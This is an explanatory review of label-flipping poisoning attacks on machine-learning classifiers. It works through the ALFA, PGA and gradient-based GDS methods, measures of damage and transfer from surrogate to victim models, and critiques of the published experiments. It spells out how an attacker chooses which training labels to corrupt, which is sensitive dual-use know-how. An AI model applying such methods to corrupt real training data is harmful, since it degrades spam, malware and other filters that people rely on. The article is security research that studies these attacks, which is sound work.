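# Does one label-poisoning attack work on spam filters, intrusion detectors, object classifiers and stock predictors?

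## What label contamination is, and what it means for an attack to carry over

Label contamination, or label flipping, is an attack on a machine-learning system in which someone changes the labels of some training examples but nothing else about them. A model trained on the altered data makes more mistakes. Researchers have studied the attack mostly on classifiers, such as programs that sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or network connections into hostile and harmless ones. A 2021 paper described its method for choosing which labels to change as generic, and named spam filtering, intrusion detection, object classification and stock prediction as applications. Judging whether one method does comparable harm in all four requires both evidence and a definition of what it means for an attack to "work".

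### Training labels and how they go wrong

In supervised learning, a developer gives a training algorithm a set of examples, each with its correct answer, or label, and the algorithm produces a model that predicts labels for new examples. In binary classification, there are two possible labels, usually written +1 and −1. Each example is a list of numbers called features. For an email, these might be counts of how often each of several thousand words occurs. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts a label from the sign of the total. The boundary between the two classes is therefore flat. The training algorithm looks for weights that keep the loss function small, where the loss is a penalty for predictions that disagree with the labels.

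Training error is the share of training examples on which the model disagrees with the given label. Test error is the share of fresh, correctly labelled examples that the model gets wrong, and it is the figure that matters to anyone relying on the model. A model trained on contaminated labels may fit them quite well, and so have a fairly low training error, but still do badly on fresh data. If the owner draws the test data from the same contaminated source, the measured test error will also be misleading.

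Many labels are wrong even without an attacker, because people get tired, misread instructions or guess at hard cases. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, argue that this makes labels easier to tamper with than features, since errors are already common in labels from outside sources. Attackers can introduce deliberate errors in several ways. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015, put online in 2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, point to collaborative spam filtering, where users' reports become training labels and anyone with an account protected by the filter can mislabel their own mail. They also mention websites that hire crowds for spam campaigns. Researchers train detectors on data from these sites, and the sites' administrators can corrupt that data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025),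 in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, add the example of a worker who labels a fixed set of images from a fixed list of answers, and so can change the labels but not the images.

### Neighbouring attacks

Label contamination is a poisoning attack, which means it interferes with training. Evasion attacks instead alter the inputs a trained model receives, as when a spammer misspells telltale words to get a message past a filter. The US standards institute NIST (2025) bases its taxonomy of attacks on this division. Poisoning has a wider effect than evasion, because a poisoned filter misjudges other people's mail until someone retrains it, while an evasive email gets only one message through.

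Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker can change. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change only labels, attacks that change features while the labels stay credible (clean-label attacks), and attacks that change both or insert fabricated examples. NIST's description of label flipping, however, also covers an adversary who generates new examples with wrong labels. Adding mislabelled examples differs from altering existing ones, even when the percentages match.

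Papers disagree about how much an attacker loses by being able to change only labels. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tried a label-flip attack against defenders who first filter out suspicious training points. It ran quickly but was significantly less effective than their own attacks, and they concluded that strong attacks in that setting seem to require control of the features. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, by contrast, studied distributed training, in which many machines each propose an update to a shared model. On two image benchmarks, their label-only attack did almost as much damage as an attacker who could submit made-up updates directly. But their attacker reads the model's parameters throughout training and picks new labels in every round, which most people with access to a labelling tool could not do.

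An attacker who can change only training labels can still pursue any of three goals. An availability attack, also called "indiscriminate" or "untargeted", raises the model's overall error, and the model may become useless. A targeted attack changes the output only on chosen inputs. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data so that the model approves one particular loan. They also found a handwritten 0, in a standard set of digits, that a linear classifier could be made to read as a 4 by changing two training labels out of thousands. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as an attack that ties a chosen answer to a trigger pattern, so that the model errs when an input carries that pattern. The number of labels an attacker must change is not comparable across these goals. Two may be enough to change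 one prediction, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how many it takes to ruin a classifier, which is the usual question in work on label contamination.

### From worm signatures to support vector machines

Poisoning research grew out of computer security. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues put words from ordinary mail into spam emails, and a filter trained on them learned to block legitimate messages. Both attacks worked through the content of the training examples. *BadLabel* (2023), a paper on learning from noisy labels, traces attacks that flip labels to Barreno and colleagues, who labelled harmless emails as spam in 2010. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied the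 support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that places its boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the classes. With spam filtering and intrusion detection in mind, they showed that an adversary who controlled some of the training data could subvert the SVM's learning, and they proposed a correction to the table of similarities between examples that it learns from. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they tried both random and chosen flips, and the chosen ones harmed even robustly trained learners. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, formulated the choice of which labels to flip as an explicit optimisation problem and gave an algorithm for it, ALFA.

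### The attacker's problem

Suppose the training set has n examples with features x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ, and the attacker may change at most B of the labels. B is the budget. Write z₁, …, zₙ for the labels after tampering, and T(z) for the classifier that the victim obtains by training on them. The attacker's problem is then:

> Choose z to maximise the test error of T(z), with zᵢ ≠ yᵢ for at most B examples,
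>
> where T(z) is the classifier f that minimises ‖f‖² + γ · Σᵢ V(zᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

The lower line is ordinary training. V is the loss on one example, ‖f‖² penalises needlessly complicated boundaries, and γ sets the balance between the two. The upper line is the attack. The problem is called bilevel because one optimisation sits inside the other. To score a set of labels, the attacker must work out what the victim would learn from it. Training reduces error, while the attacker tries to maximise it. The attacker has no access to the future data on which test error depends, so Xiao, Biggio and colleagues instead use the loss on the training examples, measured against their original labels.

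Trying every possible set of labels is impractical even on a small scale. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert counted more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways of choosing 20 labels out of 300, each of which would require training a new classifier. At a billion classifiers per second, the search would take over 200 trillion years. They started such a search on a twelve-core workstation and gave up after a month. A better exact method is unlikely to help the attacker, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the data grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For targeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips can change a single prediction is NP-complete even when the classifiers are linear.

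The attacker also cannot choose the best flips by ranking the labels by how much harm each would do alone and taking the top B. Any one flip may move the boundary, which changes how much harm all the others would do. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that such a ranking is optimal for the narrower task of pushing a single training update as far as possible in the wrong direction, for one type of model and one way of combining updates. They leave open how to find the best flips over a whole training run.

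ALFA avoids this difficulty by solving an easier problem. It looks for labels on which the original classifier has a high loss and a newly trained classifier has a low one, on the reasoning that a model that fits such labels must have moved far from the original. The algorithm makes a second copy of every example with the opposite label and gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly to prefer the flipped copy. It then alternates between two standard computations, training the SVM with the weights fixed and choosing new weights within the budget with the SVM fixed. Both steps lower the same objective, and the process usually settles in five to ten rounds. The attacker then flips the labels with the largest weights. For 300 examples, this took about three seconds.

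Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the exhaustive search with a faster heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging attack, and they had no true optimum with which to compare their result. The damage it achieves is therefore a lower limit on what the same budget allows, and a weak result may reflect a weak search as much as a robust classifier. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, who revised ALFA and compared it with three related methods, assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the training data and the system under attack. That assumption tends to overstate what a real attacker could do, and they left more limited attackers to future work.

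### Measuring the damage

The damage ratio allows attacks to be compared across datasets. It is the added test error divided by the share of the training data poisoned. If a classifier's test error rises from 5% to 17% after an attacker changes 10% of the labels, the added error is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 12/10, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the error grew by more than the share of labels changed.

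Early results on artificial two-dimensional data lie well above that line. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert trained SVMs with curved boundaries on 100 examples and used ALFA to flip 20 of the labels. Test error rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern, about 1.5 percentage points for each percent of labels flipped, and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, a ratio of about 1.8. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues flipped 20 of 200 labels, and their best method raised the error of one such SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%, a ratio of 1.9.

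The starting error and the share of labels changed limit how high the ratio can go. On test data with equal numbers in each class, random guessing gives 50% error, and a model with a higher error becomes useful again because its answers can be reversed. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert saw a cruder attack push some classifiers above 50%. If 50% is taken as the worst outcome, a classifier that starts at 5% error can reach a ratio of 4.5 when 10% of the labels change, but no more than 1.5 when 30% do. The error of a classifier that starts at 45% can rise by only five points under any attack. Ratios are therefore best compared at similar budgets, taking the starting error into account.

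Wrong labels can do harm however they are chosen, so a rise in error alone does not show that an attack is effective. The baseline is random flipping, which changes the same number of labels but picks them by chance. It requires no knowledge of the data or the model and hardly any computation. An optimised attack is effective only if it does more damage than random flipping when both change the same number of labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi therefore ran their random baseline with the same data, model and training procedure as the attack.

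Designed label flips can do much more damage than random ones. On the artificial data, 20 random flips hardly changed the error of the SVMs, while ALFA's flips raised it sharply. On five real datasets with 20% of labels flipped, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that their designed attacks brought the error close to 50%, while random flipping barely reached 30%. This may be because random flips fall on all sides of the boundary and largely cancel out, whereas designed flips push it in one direction. The damage also depends on how far the flipped examples are from the boundary. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert imitated a thoughtless labeller by flipping the examples nearest the boundary, which are the hardest to classify, and on the artificial data this was the least effective strategy. Flipping the examples furthest from the boundary, as a malicious labeller might, did more harm, though less than ALFA.

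The random-flip baseline matters even more when comparing results across domains. If random label flips damage an application nearly as much as optimised ones, the application is fragile, and the result is poor evidence that any particular attack generalises.

### What "one attack works everywhere" can mean

One version of the claim is that an attack transfers between models, meaning that the same poisoned labels harm different models. An attacker who does not know the victim model trains a stand-in, called a surrogate, chooses the labels that damage it, and hopes that they also damage the victim. Cinà and colleagues report that, under some mild conditions, attacks computed on a surrogate succeed against the victim with high probability. Such transfer was also the main advantage claimed for a 2017 attack on linear classifiers. It happens only within one dataset, because labels chosen for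 a set of emails can be tried on any number of spam filters but have no meaning for a set of photographs.

Transfer between domains is a different claim, that the same algorithm does comparable damage when run afresh on data from another application. The algorithm will almost certainly run, because the optimisation problem above uses only lists of numbers and labels of +1 or −1, whether the numbers describe words or network packets. It is less certain that the damage will be comparable. Even with a single algorithm and a single family of models, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found across ten real datasets that the share of flips needed to reduce an SVM to guessing depended greatly on how the examples were distributed.

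The claim can also mean that in each domain an attacker can change the labels. Optimisation results are not evidence for or against this. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed one framework for testing classifiers and applied it to spam filtering, biometric authentication and network intrusion detection, but they held that defining the attack scenario is ultimately specific to the application. A spam filter that learns from its users' reports takes labels from strangers by design. By contrast, NIST describes a malware classification process in which attackers can submit files but the labels come from antivirus signatures or other external methods. The extent of access also matters. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments, an attacker who could reach many labels and change a few of them often did more damage than one who changed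 the same number within a small, fixed portion of the data, presumably because a larger pool contains more labels worth changing.

The evidence from spam, network traffic, images and share prices tests these claims separately, and support for one claim does not establish the others. For example, a benchmark experiment in which the researchers flip the labels themselves can show that an attack algorithm does damage on intrusion data. Because the experiment assumes access to the labels, it cannot show that an intruder would have that access.

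## The 2017 projected-gradient attack and its transfer between models

ALFA works only against SVMs, and it assumes the attacker knows which model the victim will train. Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) tried to remove both limits in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*. Their algorithm, projected gradient ascent (PGA), chooses label flips against several kinds of classifier, and they tested whether flips chosen against one kind also harm the others. The 2021 paper that called its method generic compared it with PGA.

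### The classifier the attacker wants

PGA starts with the classifier that the attacker wants the victim to learn, which can be any rule that assigns +1 or −1 to each input. In a targeted attack, which Zhao and colleagues call an integrity attack, the rule might label certain spam messages as legitimate mail. The attacker labels some examples with the rule and trains a linear classifier on them to get the desired weights, w*.

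For an availability attack, the attacker obtains w* by training on the victim's data with every label reversed. The loss functions in the paper depend only on the product of an example's label and its score, so for a linear model, reversing all the labels just reverses the sign of every weight. The attacker's target classifier therefore gives the opposite answer to the clean one on every input.

If w stands for the weights that the victim actually learns, with the constant term included, the attacker tries to maximise the cosine of the angle between w and w*:

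> U = (w · w*) / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)

In an availability attack on a linear model, U is −1 if the victim learns the clean classifier and +1 if it learns the exact reverse. The formula ignores the lengths of the two vectors, which is reasonable because a linear classifier predicts from the sign of the score, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change that sign. But the angle is only a proxy for damage, because two classifiers at the same angle from w* can make quite different numbers of mistakes, depending on where the examples lie.

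### Computing the flips

Let sᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of example i and 0 if not, so that the label after tampering is y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2sᵢ). No gradient exists for a yes/no choice. PGA therefore lets each sᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, as ALFA does with its own weights. It starts from random values and then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how much U would change if each sᵢ rose slightly, and move all the values a short way in the direction that increases U.
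2. Project the values back onto what the budget allows, by cutting off anything below 0 or above 1 and then reducing the values until they add up to no more than B.
3. Flip the labels with the highest values, within the budget, and restore the rest.
4. Retrain the model on these labels, and use its new weights in the next round.

The algorithm stops when the values settle or after a fixed number of rounds.

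Estimating the change in U is the hard part, because the labels affect U only through training. The chain rule splits the problem into three factors:

> ∂U/∂sᵢ = (∂U/∂w) · (∂w/∂y′ᵢ) · (∂y′ᵢ/∂sᵢ)

The factor on the left follows from the formula for the cosine, and the one on the right is just −2yᵢ. The middle factor is how the result of a whole training run depends on one label. To estimate it, Zhao and colleagues use a known property of these classifiers, which is that the learned weights are a weighted sum of the training examples:

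> w = Σᵢ αᵢ y′ᵢ xᵢ

Here αᵢ measures the influence of example i on the boundary. PGA treats the α values as fixed, so that changing y′ᵢ changes w at the rate αᵢxᵢ. Flipping one label actually makes training redistribute influence among all the examples, and the paper presents the gradient as approximate.

For an SVM, this approximation estimates a gradient of zero for every example that lies well on the correct side of the boundary, because αᵢ is zero there, even though flipping the example's label might move the boundary a long way. The random start presumably helps, because it flips some of these labels by chance, and the examples do have influence once flipped. Zhao and colleagues ran PGA 50 times for each attack and kept the best result.

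A more exact gradient takes more computation. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied attacks that insert new training examples and adjust their features. They used the fact that the slope of the training loss is zero once training has finished to work out how all the weights readjust when one example changes. This requires solving a system with about as many equations as there are weights. PGA only has to train one more classifier in each round, which standard software does quickly for linear models. Zhao and colleagues found that PGA scaled much better than ALFA, whose two optimisation problems both grow with the number of examples.

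The same procedure works for some curved boundaries. A kernel SVM draws a flat boundary in a space of extra features computed from the original ones, and this boundary looks curved in the original space. A polynomial kernel creates a finite number of extra features, so w* is still a finite list of numbers. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares examples by the distance between them, corresponds to infinitely many extra features. Zhao and colleagues approximated these with a finite set of sines and cosines of random combinations of the original features.

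### Tests on five datasets

In a first demonstration on 100 artificial two-dimensional points, flipping 20 labels brought five different models very close to a boundary that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Most of the flipped points were far from the centre of their class. PGA flipped much the same points whichever model it attacked, which the researchers took as a sign that the attacks would transfer.

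They then ran availability attacks on public datasets: Australian (690 credit applications), Spambase (4,601 emails), W8a (10,000 web pages), Wine (130 wines) and Skin (5,000 pixels, labelled as skin or not). They attacked an SVM and compared PGA with ALFA and random flipping. The random baseline was the best of 50 attempts, which makes it harder to beat than an average random attack. PGA did significantly more damage than both. On W8a, the SVM's accuracy fell from 90% to 30% when PGA flipped 30% of the labels.

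An accuracy of 30% is worse than guessing between two equally common classes, and reversing the classifier's answers would raise it to 70%. PGA's target is the reversed classifier, so it doesn't stop at 50% error. The fall of 60 percentage points would give a damage ratio of 2 if it were measured on test data, but the figure's caption gives the accuracy "on training set".

### From surrogate to victim

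Zhao and colleagues also tested the case where the attacker doesn't know the victim model. On three of the datasets, they used PGA to choose up to 30% of the labels to flip against each of five surrogates. Three of the surrogates were linear: an SVM, logistic regression and a least-squares SVM. The other two were SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels. They then trained eight victims on each set of contaminated labels: the same five models; a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes/no questions about the features; a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the label of the most similar training example; and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

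The table below averages the victims' accuracy over Australian, Spambase and Skin. Lower numbers mean more damage.

| Surrogate | Three linear victims | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Least-squares SVM | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
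| Polynomial SVM | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| RBF SVM | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Flips chosen against a linear model do the most harm to other linear models, but they also work well against most other models. Flips chosen against an RBF model damage RBF models but have much less effect on linear ones. The difference is largest on the Skin dataset, where flips chosen against an RBF model cut an RBF model's accuracy to 0.38 but left a linear SVM's at 0.94. Zhao and colleagues concluded that linear models make better surrogates.

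Linear surrogates may be better partly because PGA works better on them. On Spambase, flips that PGA chose against the polynomial SVM left that model at 0.76, while flips chosen against the linear SVM brought it down to 0.62. The best flips against the polynomial model must do at least as much damage as those chosen against the linear one, so PGA cannot have found them. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks using inserted examples also sometimes did more damage when computed on a surrogate than on the victim itself, which they attributed to smoother surrogates being easier to optimise against.

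For the transfer results, Zhao and colleagues do not report the victims' accuracy before the attack or how random flips affected the eight models. It is therefore hard to tell whether the RBF-chosen flips that left a linear SVM at 0.83 on Spambase did more harm than random flips would have.

### Memorised labels

The decision-tree and nearest-neighbour columns hardly vary. This is more likely because the figures come from the training data, whose changed labels both models had memorised, than because every surrogate damages these models equally.

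Zhao and colleagues don't say explicitly which data they used for the transfer results, but it was probably the training set. They define the "test set" for evaluating an availability attack on an unknown victim as the training examples with their labels reversed. Accuracy on reversed labels is one minus accuracy on the original ones, and since they treat low numbers as successful attacks, the table presumably uses the original labels. They give each dataset's size but don't describe any split into training and test data. The caption on the W8a result also suggests that they used the training set.

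Zhao and colleagues trained the decision trees and nearest-neighbour models in MATLAB with default settings. According to MathWorks' *Classification Using Nearest Neighbors*, the default model uses only one neighbour. The nearest neighbour of a training example is the example itself, so on its own training data the model returns the stored labels, 30% of which are wrong after the attack. Its accuracy against the original labels must therefore be about 0.70, whichever labels the attacker flipped. Of the 15 nearest-neighbour results, ten are exactly 0.70 and another four are within 0.01 of it. The exception is 0.75 on Skin. That dataset has only three features, so some examples may be identical, and the model may sometimes return the label of an unflipped copy.

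Decision trees should follow the same pattern less closely. MATLAB's tree-building function, *fitctree*, grows deep trees by default, according to its MathWorks manual page. A branch can end in a single example, though the function doesn't split groups smaller than ten. Such a tree reproduces most, but not all, of its training labels. The decision trees' accuracy in the 15 tests ranges from 0.62 to 0.76.

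If this inference is right, the two columns reflect the size of the budget and provide almost no evidence about transfer, since random flips would have produced nearly the same numbers. The models might score above or below 0.70 on fresh data, depending on whether the wrong labels are scattered or clustered.

The linear results are more informative, because a linear classifier with 57 weights cannot memorise the labels of 4,601 emails. Even a model that had memorised the labels after 30% were flipped would still be right on the other 70%, so an accuracy well below 0.70 means that the model also misclassifies many examples whose labels were not changed. On Spambase, the flips chosen against the linear SVM reduced its accuracy to 0.45, so at least a quarter of all the emails had correct labels but were still misclassified. The damage to linear models is therefore real, but its size on new data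 is unknown. The measured damage is probably somewhat exaggerated, because PGA chose the flips using the same examples on which the researchers measured it.

Models built from trees can look very different when evaluated on separate test data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy on clean test data when up to 20% of the labels of handwritten digits were flipped, while logistic regression lost about 7. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found a random forest the least robust of ten models when they flipped random labels in malware data. But they place the flips in the test set in their introduction and in the training data when they describe their method, so the result is hard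 to interpret.

### Why some surrogates work

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), which came out in the same month as PGA, gives better evidence on transfer. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 examples from Spambase or from a collection of ransomware and harmless programs, and measured the error on examples that neither the victim nor the attacker had used. Their attack copied training examples, flipped the copies' labels and adjusted their features, so it changed more than label contamination allows. With 15% of the training data under the attacker's control, the error of two linear classifiers on Spambase rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network reached 25%.

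The transfer pattern resembled the one for PGA. Examples designed against one linear model harmed the other about as much, and harmed the neural network less. Examples designed against the network had much less effect on the linear models. So the asymmetry between linear and nonlinear surrogates probably wasn't caused by testing on the training set. Both teams believed they were the first to show that poisoning transfers, though Cinà and colleagues credit earlier work by Nelson, Biggio and others with introducing surrogates for poisoning.

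Demontis and colleagues offered an explanation. Suppose that an attacker can change the features of a poisoning example by a small distance ε. Let g be the direction and rate at which such changes most quickly raise the victim's loss on clean data, and let ĝ be the same for the surrogate. The attacker, who can see only the surrogate, moves the example along ĝ. The victim's loss then rises by approximately:

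> ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full knowledge would move along g itself and gain ε‖g‖. The cosine is thus the fraction of the possible damage that survives the transfer, at least for small changes. If the gradients point the same way, nothing is lost, and if they are at right angles, the attack on the surrogate does nothing to the victim. The length of g depends only on the victim, and measures how easily it can be harmed at all.

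The experiments used images of handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 training examples and a separate set of 1,000 for measuring error, and then photographs of faces. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned better with the victim's. More complex victims, meaning those freer to fit their training data closely, were more vulnerable than simpler versions of the same model. The best surrogates were usually about as complex as the victim, though attacks built on simple logistic and ridge classifiers (both linear) seemed to transfer better to linear victims in general. Simple surrogates had a clearer advantage in evasion attacks. Random forests were quite robust, as were neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model, possibly because both can fit a few strange examples without changing their predictions elsewhere.

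Given these results, the claim that linear surrogates transfer best looks like a special case. Three of the eight victims in the PGA experiments were linear, and the linear surrogates were well aligned with them. A linear surrogate might do poorly against a victim whose boundary has a very different shape. In an experiment by Muñoz-González and colleagues, digits designed to harm logistic regression had no effect on a deeper neural network, although the attacker contributed less than 1% of the training data. The explanation applies to label contamination only by analogy, because Demontis and colleagues moved the features of inserted examples and didn't flip existing labels. Alignment can be compared across different kinds of model, but their measure of complexity applies only within one kind, so it can't establish that an RBF model is more complex than a linear one.

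Later work has found more failures of transfer. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, report that existing attacks, which made small changes to training inputs, lost much of their effect when the victim used a different learning method. They designed an attack that transferred better. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports tests of FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels alone. FLIP worked when the victim network resembled the surrogate, but failed on all the other designs tested. This suggests that an attacker who can only change labels still needs a fair idea of the victim model, though it doesn't show that PGA would fail in the same way, because a backdoor has a narrower goal than an availability attack.

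### Different models, same data

In the PGA transfer tests, the attacker could be wrong about the model but knew the examples, their features and their original labels. The results therefore support a limited kind of transfer between models, strongest among linear models, but they are not evidence of transfer between domains.

Running PGA afresh on several datasets gives mixed evidence about transfer between domains. PGA beat its baselines on data from quite different sources, but the damage varied even with the same budget and an attacker who fully knew the model. With 30% of the labels changed, the least-squares SVM's accuracy fell to 0.25 on Australian but only to about 0.50 on Spambase and Skin, while the RBF model did worst on Skin. Differences in how the examples are distributed could explain much of this variation, but this is hard to judge without the starting accuracies. Of the five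 datasets, only Spambase comes from one of the four domains. Zhao and colleagues mention intrusion detection as a motivation but don't test it. Skin involves classifying single pixels by their colour values, a much simpler task than recognising an object in a photograph.

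## The 2021 attack described as generic, and the data it was tested on

PGA considers every training example for flipping, which becomes slow on large datasets. In *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, Vasu and colleagues (2021) tried to find more damaging flips while searching fewer examples. Their method, which they called generic, is an availability attack on two-class models. The attacker knows the training data and its features but can change only the labels, and may have to guess which model the victim will train.

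### Narrowing the candidates

The attack begins by training a gradient-boosted model, which consists of many small decision trees. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The gradient of the loss on an example measures how much correction the model's prediction still needs. With the usual loss for classification, the size of the gradient is the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If the model gives an email labelled as spam (1) a 98% probability of being spam, the gradient has size 0.02. At 60%, the size is 0.4.

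Vasu and colleagues computed the gradients with LightGBM, Microsoft's software for boosted trees. To save time, LightGBM can train on the examples with the largest gradients plus a random sample of the others, because the model already fits the others well. The attack does the reverse, keeping as candidates the examples with the smallest gradients plus a random sample of the rest. In tests on artificial data, the candidates were the 49% of examples with the smallest gradients and another 1% chosen at random. On real data, the candidates made up no more than 50–70% of the training set.

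A well-fitted example probably lies deep inside its own class, so a wrong label there conflicts with the labels of the examples around it. This agrees with the earlier finding that flips far from the boundary do more harm than flips close to it. The filter may also discard some of the best flips, which Vasu and colleagues accepted in exchange for a faster search.

They reported that 1,161 of the 1,200 labels flipped in one test on malware had small gradients, and took this as support for their intuition. But the filter had already filled the candidate pool with such examples. If the pool had the same mix as in the artificial tests, 98% of the candidates had small gradients, and choosing at random would have given much the same count.

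The simplest version of the attack, GDS, flips the labels of randomly chosen candidates, retrains the classifier, and repeats this many times, keeping the set of flips that caused the highest error. A second version, OGDS, chooses the candidates by optimisation instead.

### From a linear programme to a sorted list

OGDS has the same goal as ALFA: to find labels that the original classifier fits badly and a newly trained one fits well. For candidate i, let eᵢ be the original classifier's loss on the original label, and eᵢ′ its loss on the flipped label. Let εᵢ and εᵢ′ be the same two losses for the classifier trained in the latest round. Keeping the label then contributes Kᵢ to the attacker's objective, and flipping it contributes Fᵢ:

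> Kᵢ = εᵢ − eᵢ and Fᵢ = εᵢ′ − eᵢ′

Let qᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips the label and 0 if not, and let cᵢ be the cost of flipping it. In each round, the attacker solves:

> Minimise Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ)Kᵢ + qᵢFᵢ], with Σᵢ cᵢqᵢ ≤ B

This becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem with fast solvers, if each qᵢ may take any value between 0 and 1. The objective can be rearranged as:

> Σᵢ Kᵢ + Σᵢ qᵢ(Fᵢ − Kᵢ)

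The first sum is the same whatever the attacker does. If each flip counts as 1 toward the limit B, the attacker therefore does best by flipping the B candidates with the lowest values of Fᵢ − Kᵢ, leaving out any with a positive value. Fractional flips never improve the result, and the attacker can sort the candidates by this difference instead of using a solver.

For logistic regression, the difference has a simple meaning. Let mᵢ be the classifier's score for example i multiplied by the original label, so that mᵢ is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is confident. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) on the original label and log(1 + e^m) on the flipped one, and the second exceeds the first by exactly m. So:

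> Fᵢ − Kᵢ = (mᵢ in the latest round) − (mᵢ originally)

The rule flips the examples whose scores have moved furthest towards the wrong class since the attack began. There is no poisoned classifier yet in the first round, so the algorithm sets that classifier's losses to zero. The difference is then −mᵢ, so the attack starts by flipping the candidates that the original classifier gets right by the widest margin. Later rounds reinforce the shift those flips produced.

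Suppose the attacker may flip two of five labels. The second and third columns below give the probability that each classifier assigns to each example's original label. The numbers are invented.

| Example | Original classifier | Latest classifier | Keep (K) | Flip (F) | F − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.46 | −2.08 | −2.54 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.25 | −0.98 | −2.23 |
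| 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −1.10 | −1.12 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The attacker flips examples 1 and 3. The original classifier was most confident about example 4, but its score for that example has moved only about half as far as its scores for 1 and 3. Example 5's score has moved towards its correct class, so the attacker would not flip it in this round even with a larger budget.

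Vasu and colleagues named the sorting version sGDS and stated that it gives the same result as OGDS. But their printed algorithm puts all the K and F values in one list and works up from the lowest, when it should sort the differences. In the table, this would flip examples 1 and 4, because −1.10 is lower than −0.98. The two procedures agree if the "error" in the formulas is the gap between the predicted probability and the label, since F is then always −K. The paper's formulas use the loss, but the term "residual error" also appears in the text, so it isn't clear which version produced the results.

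The sorting was meant to save time, though most of the saving came from other changes. One round took 193 seconds with PGA, 25 with OGDS and 21 with sGDS. The two new attacks also needed 14 seconds at the start to compute the gradients.

### Damage to logistic regression

Vasu and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. Four of them (Spambase, Wine, Skin and Australian) came from the PGA experiments, at the same sizes. They added Banknote, which has four measurements on each of 1,372 genuine or forged banknotes, and 12,000 files from EMBER, a malware benchmark, with 2,351 features per file.

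The table gives the error of logistic regression, in percent, when the attacker also used logistic regression to choose the flips. The last two columns give the damage ratio for sGDS.

| Dataset | Clean | PGA, 10% | sGDS, 10% | PGA, 20% | sGDS, 20% | PGA, 30% | sGDS, 30% | Ratio, 10% | Ratio, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 6.8 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 45.5 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
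| Wine | 1.5 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 42.3 | 50.3 | 1.08 | 1.63 |
| Skin | 8.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 | 22.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 44.6 | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| Banknote | 1.9 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 32.0 | 53.5 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| EMBER | 41.1 | 47.1 | 52.1 | 45.5 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Australian | 12.2 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 33.9 | 30.6 | 54.5 | 0.75 | 1.41 |

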